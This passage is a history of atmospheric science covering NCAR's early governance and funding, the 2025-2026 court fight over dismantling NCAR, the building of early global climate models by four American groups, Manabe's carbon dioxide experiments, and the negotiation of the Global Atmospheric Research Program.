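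The departments do not seem to have declined. When UCAR began, its members were almost the only American universities awarding doctorates in the subject, but by 1962 between 20 and 25 institutions had an interest in it. The rise in federal science spending after Sputnik probably helped the departments more than NCAR did.

About ten of the newer universities wanted to join UCAR. Some trustees feared that a larger board would manage badly and that its members would feel less responsible for the result. In 1963 they compromised by admitting new members to a council that would review NCAR's work, while the founders kept control of the board. UCAR had 23 members by April 1966, and it replaced this arrangement with one in which representatives of all the member universities elected a board of fifteen. The founding universities lost their guaranteed seats.

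The council also reopened the question of NCAR's purpose. In March 1966 its evaluation committee said that the centre should aim above all at major discoveries, and that NCAR's aircraft, balloons and computers should serve its own scientists first. Roberts and several council members replied that NCAR was originally meant to raise the standard of the whole field and respond to the universities' needs. The committee also complained that NCAR had been slow to start programmes too large for a single university, although running such programmes was the main reason for having the centre. The trustees divided the report among their committees and the staff, and NCAR kept both purposes.

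Climate was a small part of this work, although NCAR scientists were starting to build a model of the global atmosphere. When Roberts proposed a division for applied work in 1965, his possible subjects included changing the climate "by deliberate or accidental means". The evaluation committee preferred to handle such problems within the existing organisation, and the plan shrank to a small programme with a chief and a few project managers.

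Money was tighter than the Blue Book had promised:

| Fiscal year | First request | Final budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $1.1 million | $0.5 million |
| 1963 | $9 million | $5 million |
| 1964 | $11 million, including construction | $9 million |
| 1965 | $24.9 million, including $11.3 million for a computer | $7.8 million |

The figure for 1966 was $10.3 million, still well below the planned $14 million to $15 million.

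These cuts raised the question of whether NCAR should seek other sponsors. In May 1958 the university committee had generally thought it undesirable for all government support to come from one agency, but Roberts came to the opposite view. He argued that one agency with full responsibility would defend NCAR more strongly than several with a partial interest. He also argued that if NCAR had its own line in that agency's budget, it would compete less with the universities for project grants, a competition they had long feared. In April 1964 the trustees agreed to rely on the National Science Foundation for NCAR's operations and to accept other agencies' money only for special items.

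UCAR did keep a little money of its own from the fee the foundation paid it to manage NCAR, and this proved useful within weeks of the trustees' decision. In May 1964 the government's chief auditor ruled that the foundation could not pay for leased aircraft without special permission from Congress, so Roberts spent $28,587 of UCAR's money to lease a research plane for four months.

### The attempt to break up NCAR

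On 16 December 2025 Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, announced on social media that the National Science Foundation "will be breaking up" NCAR. Nobody had told NCAR or UCAR, which by then had 129 member colleges and universities. *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Colorado, sets out the sequence of events.

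The day after Vought's announcement, the foundation promised to ask researchers and other agencies for their views. In January it invited proposals, due by 13 March. But on 12 February it told NCAR that it had already decided to transfer the NCAR-Wyoming Supercomputing Center, in Cheyenne, to another operator, and foundation staff were preparing to hand the centre to the University of Wyoming. UCAR had run it since it opened in 2012, with 60 full-time staff and nearly $30 million a year. The previous year, 3,752 researchers from more than 400 institutions had used it. When UCAR's leaders asked the responsible official for a reason, he answered, "Because NSF has said so." UCAR sued in March.

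On 1 June Judge R. Brooke Jackson ordered the foundation not to remove any of UCAR's or NCAR's rights, resources or responsibilities connected with the Wyoming centre while the case continued. The foundation had argued there was nothing to review yet, since it had not chosen a new operator and its officials' statements "could have been misinterpreted". Jackson found that the decision was final. He also found that UCAR was likely to prove it unlawful, because the foundation had given no reason for it and had ignored its own consultation, which had drawn about 2,500 responses. The foundation admitted it had not yet properly considered them.

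Judge Jackson was more cautious about the motive. UCAR alleges that the administration was punishing Colorado for imprisoning Tina Peters, a former county clerk convicted in an election-tampering scheme. President Trump wanted her released and had attacked Colorado's governor over the case the day before Vought's announcement. The federal government also took several other measures against the state that week. Jackson wrote that this timing considerably strengthened the inference that retaliation "played at least some role". But he stopped short of finding that the administration had retaliated, and his ruling did not depend on it.

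Some of the evidence suggests other motives. On 19 November, almost a month before Trump's remarks, the budget office already had a memo about breaking up NCAR. Internal messages also raised concerns about UCAR's diversity programmes and the use of its research to support climate policy. Jackson would not uphold the decision on these grounds, because the foundation had never given them as its reasons. The memo makes it unlikely that the whole plan originated in December, but it does not rule out retaliation, since Trump had been pressing the governor about Peters for months.

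The Environmental Defense Fund sued on 20 August, arguing that the administration has no authority to close NCAR at all (Clark, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*). UCAR then expanded its own complaint. It now alleges that a White House aide emailed officials from several agencies on 15 December, calling them to an urgent discussion of what they could do "with respect to Colorado", and accuses the administration of illegally holding back records (Booth, 2026, *New evidence shows Boulder climate lab was dismantled*). The foundation did not respond to Booth's request for comment. At the beginning of September 2026 the June order still protected the Wyoming centre, but it did not cover the rest of NCAR. UCAR was asking the court to make the order permanent.

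### What the consortium could protect

UCAR could take its sponsor to court because it is a separate corporation with its own contracts, property and staff. The managers of an ordinary government laboratory would have found it much harder to resist. UCAR also holds title to the Wyoming centre, though not to the original site in Boulder, but its agreements allow the foundation to direct it to transfer that title to someone else. The February letter also barred UCAR and NCAR from commenting publicly on the restructuring without the foundation's approval.

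The law has so far protected UCAR from an unexplained decision, but not from losing its sponsor. Jackson acknowledged that the foundation might have reached the same result after reading the responses. His order also could not undo the staff departures that had already begun. UCAR reported losing 33 people over the winter and spring, including eight from its computing laboratory, and at least half of those eight cited uncertainty about its future. It expected recruiting and training each replacement to take between six months and three years. These figures come from UCAR's managers, who had an interest in showing harm, but the judge accepted them as evidence of a loss that money could not repair.

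A wider group of federal sponsors, as the university committee had wanted in 1958, might have given NCAR more defenders, but the centre would still have been subject to the budget office, which oversees spending across the federal government. Sponsors outside Washington would have offered more independence, but UCAR had rarely raised enough money from them. In 1968 it put together about $178,000 from private donors and its own reserves for a small building in Boulder. The foundation supplied the land on the condition that the government would own the building after 25 years.

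## Four American groups build models of the global atmosphere

When NCAR began building a model of the global atmosphere in 1964, three other American groups already had one running. They were at the Weather Bureau, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. All of them were trying to improve on an experiment that Norman Phillips carried out in Princeton in 1955 and published the following year.

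### Phillips's experiment

The Princeton forecasters had started from measured weather. Phillips instead started with air at rest, on a rotating planet with more heat near the equator, to see whether it would settle into the general circulation, the lasting pattern of trade winds, westerlies and storms that carries heat towards the poles. Theorists had been trying to derive this pattern on paper since the 19th century, and in 1952 the Swedish climatologist Bert Bolin saw "very little hope" of success. Phillips was more optimistic because experimenters in Chicago had produced weather-like swirls just by heating the rim of a rotating pan of water.

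His computer had five kilobytes of working memory, so he simplified the planet to a cylinder, 17 grid cells high and 16 around, with two layers of air. Over about a month of simulated time, a jet stream formed, along with a disturbance that looked much like real weather. The American Institute of Physics credits the experiment with settling an old argument by showing that giant eddies move much of the energy and momentum around the planet.

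The model could not represent the tropics realistically because it assumed Charney's near-balance between air pressure and the Earth's rotation, which does not hold near the equator. The calculation also broke down after about a month. A grid cannot represent waves shorter than two of its cells. When the equations generate one, it appears in the results as a false, longer wave, and energy builds up in these waves until the computed values grow without limit.

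Von Neumann called a conference to publicise the experiment and raise money. In 1955 the Weather Bureau created a research section to build on the experiment. Joseph Smagorinsky, who had worked on the ENIAC forecasts, led the section.

### How a general circulation model works

Modellers divide the atmosphere into boxes, stacked in levels above a grid on the Earth's surface. The computer stores a few numbers for each box: the wind, the temperature, the pressure and the amount of water vapour. Four equations determine how these numbers change:

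Motion: Du/Dt = −(1/ρ)∇p − 2Ω × u + g + F

Heat: c DT/Dt = (1/ρ) Dp/Dt + Q

Moisture: Dq/Dt = E − P

Mass: Dρ/Dt = −ρ ∇·u

As before, D/Dt is the rate of change following a parcel of air. In the first equation, differences in pressure p, the Earth's rotation Ω, gravity g and friction F change the speed or direction of the wind u, and ρ is the density of the air. In the second, air with temperature T and heat capacity c warms when compressed or when radiation and condensation supply heat Q. In the third, the water vapour q in a parcel increases with evaporation E and decreases with condensation P. In the last, air becomes less dense where the winds spread apart. The gas law, p = ρRT, where R is a constant, connects pressure, density and temperature.

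Meteorologists call these the primitive equations. Early modellers replaced the vertical part of the first one with a simple balance between the weight of the air and its pressure. The change removed most sound waves but kept gravity waves, and it worked at the equator.

Computers can only do arithmetic, so modellers replace each gradient with a difference between neighbouring boxes. Suppose the wind blows from the west at 10 metres a second, the boxes are 500 km wide, and the air in the box to the west is 2 °C colder. In ten minutes the wind moves the air 6 km, or 1.2 percent of a box's width. The box therefore cools by 1.2 percent of 2 °C, or 0.024 °C. The computer works out every such change for every box, stores the new values and starts again from them. One simulated year takes 52,560 of these ten-minute steps.

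Most of the difficulty lies in the terms F, Q, E and P. In *Joseph Smagorinsky* (Weart, 1989), an interview, Smagorinsky said that modellers often wrote a single letter for a process because they did not know how to describe it. A cumulus cloud is far smaller than a grid box, and the absorption of radiation depends on individual molecules. For each such process, modellers need a parameterization, a simplified formula for what the grid is too coarse to represent. Smagorinsky's group treated soil as a bucket 15 cm deep. Rain and melting snow filled it, evaporation emptied it, and any overflow counted as runoff. Clouds were harder to represent, and in some early models the whole cloud cover of a box switched on or off as the average humidity crossed a threshold.

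Modellers then have to check the simulated climate against the real one. Wetherald, who worked at Smagorinsky's laboratory, describes its procedure in *Greenhouse Warming Research*. For the control run, the group ran the model with the present amount of carbon dioxide until the average temperature stopped drifting, then averaged the results, usually over ten or more simulated years, to remove natural variation. The group could then repeat the calculation with one thing changed and subtract the control climate from the new one, which was the closest anyone could come to experimenting on a second Earth.

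In the 1960s the real climate was poorly known. One expert thought the usual figures for the atmosphere's water and energy budgets might be wrong by as much as half, and Smagorinsky remarked in 1969 that the differences between simulations were about as large as the uncertainty in the observations. Some theorists also doubted that a successful simulation would explain anything. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz complained that the method "yields little insight", because the computed numbers could be as hard to understand as measurements.

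### What a finer grid costs

If modellers halve the distance between grid points, they need twice as many points in each horizontal direction, and so four times as many boxes. They must also halve the time step, because a wave now crosses a grid space in half the time. The computer therefore has to do about eight times as much work to simulate the same period. In general

work ∝ L / (Δx)³

where L is the number of levels and Δx is the horizontal spacing.

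In the late 1960s Smagorinsky's laboratory had a Univac 1108, which took 45 minutes to simulate one day of the atmosphere on a grid with points about 500 km apart. Ten simulated years would have taken 114 days of continuous computing. With points 250 km apart, the same ten years would have taken two and a half years. At 125 km, simulating one day would have taken two days.

Faster computers helped less than one might expect. *A Brief History of Atmospheric General Circulation Modeling* (Edwards, 2000) gives the laboratory's own ratings of its computers' power, which rose from 1 in 1956 to 3,000 in 1974. The cube root of 3,000 is about 14, so if the modellers had used all the extra power for a finer horizontal grid, the spacing would have shrunk only about fourteenfold. They also wanted to use it for more vertical levels, longer runs and a simulated ocean.

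The ocean took especially long to simulate because its currents need centuries to settle, while the atmosphere adjusts within weeks. Syukuro Manabe, who led the atmospheric modelling under Smagorinsky, and the oceanographer Kirk Bryan saved computer time by simulating a much longer period for the ocean than for the atmosphere. They computed twelve days of ocean, then three hours of atmosphere, let the two exchange heat and moisture, and repeated the cycle. The run they published in 1969 still took about 1,100 hours of computer time. Bryan wrote that the run was in one sense a failure, because after a simulated century the deep ocean was nowhere near equilibrium.

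These costs largely determined who could take part. Most groups that built GCMs owned or had access to a supercomputer, and in the 1950s and 1960s these were usually American groups with government sponsors. Others had to build models that needed less computing. Julian Adem in Mexico City built a model with a coarse map but many land and ocean processes, to predict unusual conditions a few months ahead. In the 1970s James Hansen's group at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York used cells 1,000 km across. Its model ran about ten times as fast as some rival models, so the group could run many experiments.

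### The four groups

| | Weather Bureau | UCLA | NCAR | Livermore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Joseph Smagorinsky, Syukuro Manabe | Yale Mintz, Akio Arakawa | Akira Kasahara, Warren Washington | Cecil Leith |
| Began | 1955 | 1961 | 1964 | About 1958 |
| Who did the work | Scientists with a large programming staff | Arakawa wrote the first code, and students helped | Staff of a national centre | Leith, later with a few students |
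| Support | Weather Bureau | University department, with help from IBM | National Science Foundation | Atomic Energy Commission |
| Computer | A series of its own, including IBM's Stretch | Whatever time Mintz could get | Control Data 6600 from 1966 | LARC, new in 1960 |
| Early model | Nine levels, one hemisphere, no geography | Two levels, whole globe, real coasts and mountains | Two levels, whole globe | Five levels, equator to 60° north |
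| How others learned of it | Journal papers | Students, visitors and shared code | Papers, later a documented model for universities | Films and talks |

Smagorinsky's section, which became the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) in 1963 and moved to Princeton in 1968, had the steadiest support of the four groups. Manabe arrived from Tokyo in 1959 and could concentrate on the physics and mathematics because programmers wrote most of the code. Smagorinsky also planned ahead, and by the late 1950s he was looking for someone to model the ocean. He hired Bryan in 1961, after a Japanese and a German candidate turned him down.

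At UCLA, Mintz never learned to program. He recruited Arakawa, another Tokyo meteorologist, who first persuaded him to slow down and find equations that would stay stable over long runs. Kasahara had also trained at Tokyo University, so three of the four American groups relied on scientists trained in Japan, where physics graduates had poor job prospects after the war.

The Weather Bureau and UCLA groups made opposite choices with their limited computer time, as the computer scientist Easterbrook describes in an extract from his book *Computing the Climate*. Smagorinsky and Manabe left out half the planet and all its geography so that their model could have nine vertical levels, reaching into the stratosphere. Mintz and Arakawa wanted real continents, which limited them to two levels. Nine levels turned out to suit the carbon dioxide problem better, because the effect of the gas depends on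 how temperature changes with height.

The groups also dealt differently with the false waves that had ended Phillips's run. Leith made the air in his model artificially viscous, which damped small waves but caused serious problems of its own. Arakawa rearranged the arithmetic so that it conserved the energy of the flow and the average of its squared spin, as the real equations do for a simple two-dimensional flow. This kept energy from piling up in the shortest waves. Arakawa's method was more elegant, and it was probably the main reason other groups wanted UCLA's code.

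NCAR started last and concentrated on numerical methods. By about 1970, Kasahara and Washington had a six-layer model on a 5° grid that could also run at 0.625° over a limited area. The area was limited because, by the cube rule, a grid eight times finer takes about 500 times as much computation to cover the same area.

### Why Livermore's model died out and UCLA's spread

Leith had a doctorate in mathematics and had spent more than a decade simulating nuclear explosions. He thought a test ban might soon reduce that work, and he knew Livermore was about to receive a computer ten times faster than its existing one. Edward Teller, the laboratory's director, encouraged him to try simulating the atmosphere. Leith spent the summer of 1960 in Stockholm, writing the program from the new machine's manual, and had it running before most of his colleagues had started using the computer.

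*At the dawn of global climate modeling* (Hamilton, 2020) makes a strong case for Leith's priority. His model probably had a working water cycle by the end of 1960, before Smagorinsky's did, and it was the first to include day and night. He showed the results as colour films made with a Hollywood title company. A single map could show only about 1,000 of the more than 50,000 numbers that made up the model's state at any moment, and the films solved this problem. Some colleagues accused him of showmanship and later made films themselves. NCAR bought its own display equipment largely because its modellers had seen his.

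But Leith published almost nothing about the results. Scientists at Livermore did much of their work in secret and rarely wrote for journals, and figures good enough to print were hard to produce. He described the model in full only once, in 1965, and did not even mention that the program had run. By then his interest had shifted to turbulence. A student, Michael MacCracken, made a two-dimensional version of the model to study ice ages, and others used versions of that into the 1980s. Leith moved to NCAR in 1968 and did not work on the original again.

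Leith's failure to publish cannot be the whole explanation, because Mintz and Arakawa also left much of their work unpublished. So did Andrew Gilchrist and his colleagues at the UK Meteorological Office. According to *1955-65*, a University of Michigan web history of the period, they described their early model mostly in internal memos and remain almost unknown for it, yet their section grew into the Hadley Centre, one of the world's main climate laboratories. The British group had an institution that kept the work going after individuals lost interest, and UCLA had students who took it elsewhere, but Leith had neither.

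People mattered so much because the programs were hard to understand. Phillips recalled that early modellers were like "a secret code society", who passed on their craft through apprenticeship. Someone who had worked on a model at UCLA could take the code to a new job, get it running and teach others to change it. IBM also wrote a manual for the UCLA model. Edwards traces where its versions went:

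| UCLA version | Groups that took it up |
|---|---|
| First, late 1960s | RAND Corporation (through a UCLA graduate, Lawrence Gates), then Oregon State University |
| Second, early 1970s | Goddard Institute for Space Studies and two other NASA laboratories |
| Third, mid-1970s | US Navy forecasters in California, Meteorological Research Institute in Japan |
| Fourth, late 1970s | The Navy and NASA again, Colorado State University, Taiwan's weather bureau and Livermore |

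So Livermore eventually imported a descendant of UCLA's model, having let its own lapse.

Some groups also shared methods and code. While visiting Smagorinsky's laboratory in the early 1970s, two Australians worked out a new numerical method that represented weather patterns as a sum of smooth waves around the globe instead of as values in boxes. They used it to build a model at home, and the laboratory then imported their code. NCAR also started from the Australian model when it replaced its own in the late 1970s. NCAR later added parts from a European forecasting centre and from Smagorinsky's laboratory, and wrote manuals so that researchers at its member universities could use the result, called the Community Climate Model. Researchers could then learn modelling with less help from an insider.

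### Carbon dioxide in a single column of air

The carbon dioxide calculation that made Manabe famous grew out of interest in weather control. In the mid-1960s, Smagorinsky and Teller were on a National Research Council committee that was trying to separate sound weather modification from quackery. A National Science Foundation official asked the committee whether anyone knew what carbon dioxide did to the atmosphere. Smagorinsky replied that his laboratory could now calculate the radiation far more accurately. He then asked Manabe for a simple radiation calculation, and Manabe suggested also including convection, the rising of warm air.

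This addition was crucial because Callendar and most of his successors had balanced the energy only at the ground, treating the heat that air currents carry away as more or less fixed. In 1963 the German meteorologist Fritz Möller added water vapour feedback to such a calculation and found that small changes in his assumptions changed the answers enormously. According to Mitchell's *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*, Möller concluded that the carbon dioxide theory of climatic variations had become "very questionable".

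The error was in the method. If the ground warms more than the air above it, rising air and evaporation quickly carry the extra heat upwards, so the surface and the lower atmosphere warm together. How much they warm depends on the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. *Manabe’s Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* (Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy, 2022) shows that earlier researchers had each used some of the necessary ingredients, but none had combined them all.

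Manabe and Wetherald represented the global average atmosphere as a single column of air in *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (1967), because a full GCM would have needed too much computer time. The column had 9 or 18 layers. The computer calculated how much sunlight and infrared each layer absorbed and how much infrared it gave off, and changed its temperature accordingly. Wherever the air cooled with height by more than 6.5 °C per kilometre, the program moved heat upwards until it no longer did, as a crude substitute for convection. It also kept relative humidity fixed, so that warmer air held more vapour. The computer repeated these steps until the column lost as much energy to space as it received from the sun.

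Doubling carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million warmed the surface by about 2.3 °C, and halving it to 150 cooled the surface by about as much. These nearly equal changes supported the logarithmic form of Arrhenius's rule, but with a much lower sensitivity. When Manabe and Wetherald held the amount of water vapour constant instead of the relative humidity, the temperature changed only about half as much. Doubling carbon dioxide also cooled the model's stratosphere by several degrees, because carbon dioxide there sends more heat to space. Satellites and other instruments later observed this cooling, although the loss of ozone caused part of it. A brighter sun would have warmed the stratosphere, so the cooling helps to distinguish the effect of carbon dioxide from that of the sun.

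The geochemist Wallace Broecker said this paper convinced him that warming was something to worry about. But Jeevanjee and colleagues point out that the clear-sky version comes close to today's central estimate of 3 °C partly because errors cancel. It left out the extra warming from changes in clouds and snow, but mistakes in the radiation scheme made up for this.

Manabe also used his early results to predict that the world would warm by about 0.8 °C between 1900 and 2000 if carbon dioxide rose by 25 percent. Easterbrook reports that the gas rose by 23 percent and the temperature by 0.82 °C. The close match is probably due partly to chance, because the prediction left out the ocean's slowing of the warming, other greenhouse gases and the cooling haze from industry, which partly offset one another.

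### Carbon dioxide in three dimensions

The first GCM experiment on doubled carbon dioxide followed eight years later, in *Effects of Doubling the CO2 Concentration on the Climate* (Manabe and Wetherald, 1975). The model had nine levels and a simplified map with land on one side and ocean on the other. The ocean was a "swamp", which supplied water to the air but could not store heat. Sunlight stayed at its yearly average, so there were no seasons. Cloud cover was also fixed, but the model calculated winds, rain, soil moisture, snow and sea ice.

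Wetherald put the average surface warming at about 3 °C, while the American Institute of Physics gives 3.5 °C. The warming exceeded the 1967 figure mainly because retreating snow exposed darker ground, which absorbed more sunlight, causing more warming and melting more snow. The effect was strongest at high latitudes, where cold, stable air also kept the extra heat near the ground. In the tropics, convection spread the heat upwards. Evaporation and rainfall both increased, by 3.7 percent according to Wetherald.

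The experiment also tested the main assumption of 1967, that relative humidity stays constant. This time the computer calculated water vapour from winds, evaporation and rain, so relative humidity could change. Held (2012), a climate scientist at the same laboratory, notes that vapour increased at roughly the rate needed to keep relative humidity constant, and that later models have agreed remarkably well on this.

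Manabe and Wetherald warned readers not to rely too heavily on their exact figures. They had compared two settled climates without simulating the change from one to the other, which a real ocean would slow down. Their model also kept clouds fixed. This was at least as serious a limitation, because clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and nobody could tell which effect would grow more in a warmer world. *A CO2-climate sensitivity study with a mathematical model of the global climate* (Manabe and Stouffer, 1979) replaced the swamp ocean with a layer of water that could store heat. By then, Manabe's latest estimate of the warming from doubled CO2 was about 2 °C.

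### Were the models independent evidence?

Critics could object that modellers had adjusted their parameterizations until the simulated climate looked right, so its resemblance to the real climate proved little. History gives this objection some support. In the early 1980s, several groups matched the ups and downs of global temperature since the late 19th century partly by including changes in the sun. Nobody had a convincing physical reason for the sun to have an effect of the size they needed, and the American Institute of Physics calls choosing that size to fit the temperature record "dangerously close to fudging".

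A model can also match observations for the wrong reasons without any tuning. Air pressure in the tropics rises and falls twice a day, in a tide that reaches about 1.2 hectopascals above and below the average at the equator. Leith's model produced a similar tide of about 0.9 hectopascals. This delighted people who saw his films, because the tide's cause had long been a puzzle. But one of the main causes of the real tide is the heating of ozone in the stratosphere, which Leith's model left out. Hamilton thinks the model's artificial upper boundary trapped the tide's energy and largely made up for the missing heat.

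Shared code also made agreement between models weaker evidence, because the models might have inherited the same mistake. When NCAR joined an ocean model to its atmosphere model in the late 1970s, its results resembled those of Manabe and Bryan, but it had started from Bryan's ocean model. Smagorinsky complained that groups tended to copy whatever had already succeeded. New groups usually began by trying to reproduce everyone else's results, and some took a long time to move on to anything new.

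The modellers had adjusted their models to the present climate, but their best reply to the charge of tuning was that they could not have adjusted them to a climate with doubled carbon dioxide, because no one had observed one. They could also point to results they had not built in. In 1975, when Manabe and Bryan gave their coupled model roughly realistic continents, it produced deserts in the Sahara and the American Southwest and heavy rain in Brazil. The seasons were a harder test, because a formula adjusted to suit January might fail in July. Mintz and Arakawa roughly reproduced the seasonal shifts in 1972, and Manabe's group soon did the same. These tests made it much less likely that the models worked only because of convenient adjustments, but they gave little evidence of how clouds would respond to lasting warming.

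When models agree, how closely they are related matters more than how many there are. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Charney reviewed the evidence in 1979, concentrating on Manabe's model and Hansen's. Hansen had taken his method for air movement from Arakawa, but his radiation equations came from his research on the atmosphere of Venus, so the two models differed in the part that matters most for the direct effect of carbon dioxide. Both models warmed when carbon dioxide increased, as did the one- and two-dimensional models the panel compared them with, which left out the detailed simulation of winds and so could not share its faults.

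The models' agreement was good evidence that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but far weaker evidence of how much. Hansen's model warmed by about 4 °C, twice as much as Manabe's latest, and neither group could calculate clouds from basic physics. More models would not have settled the amount without measurements of clouds, winds and moisture from parts of the globe where observations were still sparse.

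## The Global Atmospheric Research Program, 1961 to 1982

WMO and ICSU set up the Global Atmospheric Research Program (GARP) to collect the global measurements that modellers lacked, and ran it together from 1967 to 1982. Negotiating it took six years. Much of the evidence about those years comes from three of the negotiators: Jule Charney, Thomas Malone and the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin. Heymann worked from official reports, the later recollections of Charney and Malone, and several hundred of Bolin's letters and papers from a basement at Stockholm University. He could not check many of the details against other archives.

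### From the Vienna summit to the United Nations

In early 1961, President Kennedy's science advisers asked Charney to suggest a peaceful use of space technology that the United States could share with the Soviet Union. The first American weather satellite, TIROS I, had gone into orbit in April 1960. Charney and Malone wrote their proposal after meeting other leading meteorologists in Boston on 21 February. The White House planned to present it to Nikita Khrushchev at the Vienna summit in June, but the summit went badly and nothing came of the proposal there.

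Malone got another chance on 31 August, when he spoke to officials collecting ideas for Kennedy's address to the United Nations. In Malone and Perry's *Interview of Thomas F. Malone* (1988), he recalled that the physicist Isidor Rabi fell asleep during the talk and that two officials had a big argument about something he had since forgotten. The officials decided the subject was suitable, and on 25 September Kennedy proposed cooperation in weather prediction, alongside a nuclear test ban and a ban on weapons in space.

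Malone called the original proposal "very naive" and told Perry that nobody looking for the seeds of GARP would find them in it. Joseph Smagorinsky, who chaired a discussion published in *The Impact of the Global Atmospheric Research Program on Observing Programs* (Singer, Zipser and colleagues, 1970), said the main motive at the start was politicians' desire for international cooperation and a peaceful reason to be in space, rather than pure science.

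The General Assembly took up Kennedy's suggestion in resolution 1721, on 20 December 1961. The resolution called for research into the forces that affect climate and the possibility of large-scale weather modification, and for better forecasting through regional centres. It asked WMO to work out the organisation and funding in consultation with ICSU.

Malone thought this gave too much to WMO's weather services and too little to university scientists. In 1962 he was a volunteer assistant to Herbert Hollomon, the Commerce Department official responsible for the Weather Bureau, and persuaded him that governments and scientists should share the programme. In July, Hollomon told Malone to fly to Washington to meet Richard Gardner of the State Department, but had already won Gardner over by the time Malone arrived. That December, at the suggestion of the United States, the General Assembly adopted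 resolution 1802, which invited ICSU to develop a research programme to complement WMO's. This account of how the resolution came about is Malone's.

### Charney's three-part plan

At the request of Kennedy's science adviser, the National Academy of Sciences produced a three-volume review of atmospheric research in spring 1962. The Chicago meteorologist Sverre Petterssen directed the review, and more than two hundred scientists contributed. The Petterssen report recommended raising American spending on the field from $217 million in 1961 to $605 million in 1971. Every major area would gain, which probably made it easier for so many people to agree. The last chapter proposed an international programme, including a World Weather Watch, through which national weather services would share observations. WMO's members approved the concept of the Watch in April 1963, as Rasmussen recounts in *International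 Cooperation in Meteorology*.

Outsiders found this breadth less persuasive. Malone and a colleague once worked through the night on a presentation for the Commerce and State Departments, and Gardner "demolished" it. Malone later thought Gardner had been right, because the plan lacked focus, and he credited Charney with supplying it.

Charney argued in a position paper, probably written in late 1961 or early 1962, that computer models had overtaken the observations. More weather stations and ships of the usual kind could never cover the oceans and the tropics. He proposed to

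1. spend five to ten years developing instruments for satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys,
2. measure the whole atmosphere once or twice a day for several weeks or months, and
3. use the results to improve the models and test forecasts several weeks long.

The time limit made the plan more realistic, since governments could lend ships and aircraft for a few months without committing to a permanent network.

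There was also a theoretical reason to think that better data would help. At the time, useful large-scale forecasts reached no further than three to five days, according to Legg (2011), in *Global Atmospheric Research Program (GARP) Records*. Part of the trouble is that small errors in the starting conditions grow. If they double every d days, a forecast stays useful for roughly

t = d × log₂(E / e)

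days, where e is the starting error and E is the largest error a forecaster can tolerate. Suppose errors double every three days, the measured winds are wrong by 1 metre a second, and the forecast becomes useless at 8 metres a second. It then lasts nine days. Halving the starting error adds three days, and halving it again adds only another three, so better measurements extend a forecast but can't extend it indefinitely. Malone recalled that early computer runs by Charney and Smagorinsky suggested a range of about ten days. Such a range gave the programme a definite goal that officials could understand.

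It also appealed to several patrons. Conway (2010) writes in *The World According to GARP* that American scientists wanted global data for their models, politicians found it useful to agree, and the military wanted global forecasts for its own purposes.

### A year of committees

Resolution 1802 left open which part of ICSU should plan the research. The obvious candidate was the International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics, which had its own association for meteorology. Many of the association's officers thought it should run the programme. Others wanted the whole union to run it, or several unions together. The director of the British Meteorological Office thought ICSU should leave the programme to WMO. Malone wanted a special committee, like the one that had run the International Geophysical Year.

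The geophysics union took up the question at its assembly in Berkeley in August 1963. Malone told Perry that a senior British meteorologist had wagged a finger in his face there and warned, "we will destroy you if you try it". Malone's proposal failed, and in November ICSU instead created an Inter-Union Committee on Atmospheric Science, with Bolin as chairman and representatives from four unions and five associations. The committee had until the following June to collect proposals from ICSU's members and report on them.

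Bolin soon concluded that a committee like this could not design an ambitious programme. In a letter to Norman Phillips, he called the formal difficulties "just unbelievable" and said it was wrong to start from the top. Even the heads of the meteorology association, who wanted the programme for themselves, thought a permanent committee of this kind would waste many valuable scientists' time.

Bolin solved the problem by getting the committee to abolish itself. It met in Florence on 14 and 15 May 1964, while ICSU's Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) was holding a conference there. Only the United States had submitted a detailed plan, though West Germany, Thailand, Israel and New Zealand had sent smaller proposals. Bolin persuaded the members to support the American plan, refer the other proposals to the meteorology association, and hand the planning over to a new COSPAR working group. Five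 days later COSPAR agreed to set up the group and made Bolin its chairman.

Joseph Kaplan, the president of the geophysics union, had missed the Florence meeting and was "not at all happy" with the result. But he trusted Bolin and wanted the programme to go ahead. In June ICSU's executive committee compromised. It accepted the American plan in principle and let the inter-union committee dissolve, but insisted that the planning take place under the geophysics union. ICSU's president then gave Kaplan and Bolin considerable freedom to choose the members of a new, smaller committee. This was the kind of committee Bolin had wanted, although he had argued against placing it under the geophysics union. He became its chairman and Malone its secretary.

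Reginald Sutcliffe, a British vice president of the meteorology association, had already complained that the Florence meeting was too hasty. In September he objected to "a few dynamicists chosen on an individual basis". He wrote that this would let "certain enthusiasts" press on with their own programmes, when it was more important to encourage atmospheric science "over a broad front".

Sutcliffe had a point, because the small committee started with a plan from one country, and the committee's leaders had helped to write or promote it. A 1963 academy report had also covered the upper atmosphere and atmospheric chemistry, but GARP concentrated on large-scale weather. However, the broader committee had attracted only one detailed proposal, and Charney did consult specialists in ocean-air interaction, satellites and balloons. Heymann thinks competition may also have influenced Sutcliffe, since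 Sutcliffe had earlier called for WMO to have its own research programme.

Malone's account in the 1988 interview went almost directly from Berkeley to the final committee and left out the inter-union committee. He also remembered COSPAR passing up the chance to lead, although Bolin's letters show that it accepted in May 1964. Malone may have been thinking of another meeting.

The new committee met only three times, between February 1965 and March 1967, and left most of the work to small groups of scientists. At one session in Geneva, Malone had to send someone to get Charney out of bed after a late night. Charney then gave what Malone called the most beautiful lecture he had ever heard, with WMO's secretary-general in the audience. Malone believed the lecture won over WMO, but there seems to be no independent account of it.

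### Why governments and scientists could both accept it

In the summer of 1967, about seventy scientists met near Stockholm for two weeks to review the plan. They agreed on two aims, which Gates and Newson (2006) quote in *Historia del Programa Mundial de Investigaciones Climáticas*. The main aim was to understand the physical processes behind large-scale changes in the weather. The other was to study what determines the statistics of the general circulation, which might lead to a better understanding of climate.

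When Bolin presented the plan to meteorologists in Switzerland that autumn, John Mason, the new director of the British Meteorological Office, attacked it. Malone remembered him going red in the face and calling it crazy. Sutcliffe spoke next and said the plan might have flaws but was "worth a try". Malone called a vote, and the plan passed. In October, WMO and ICSU formally agreed to establish GARP.

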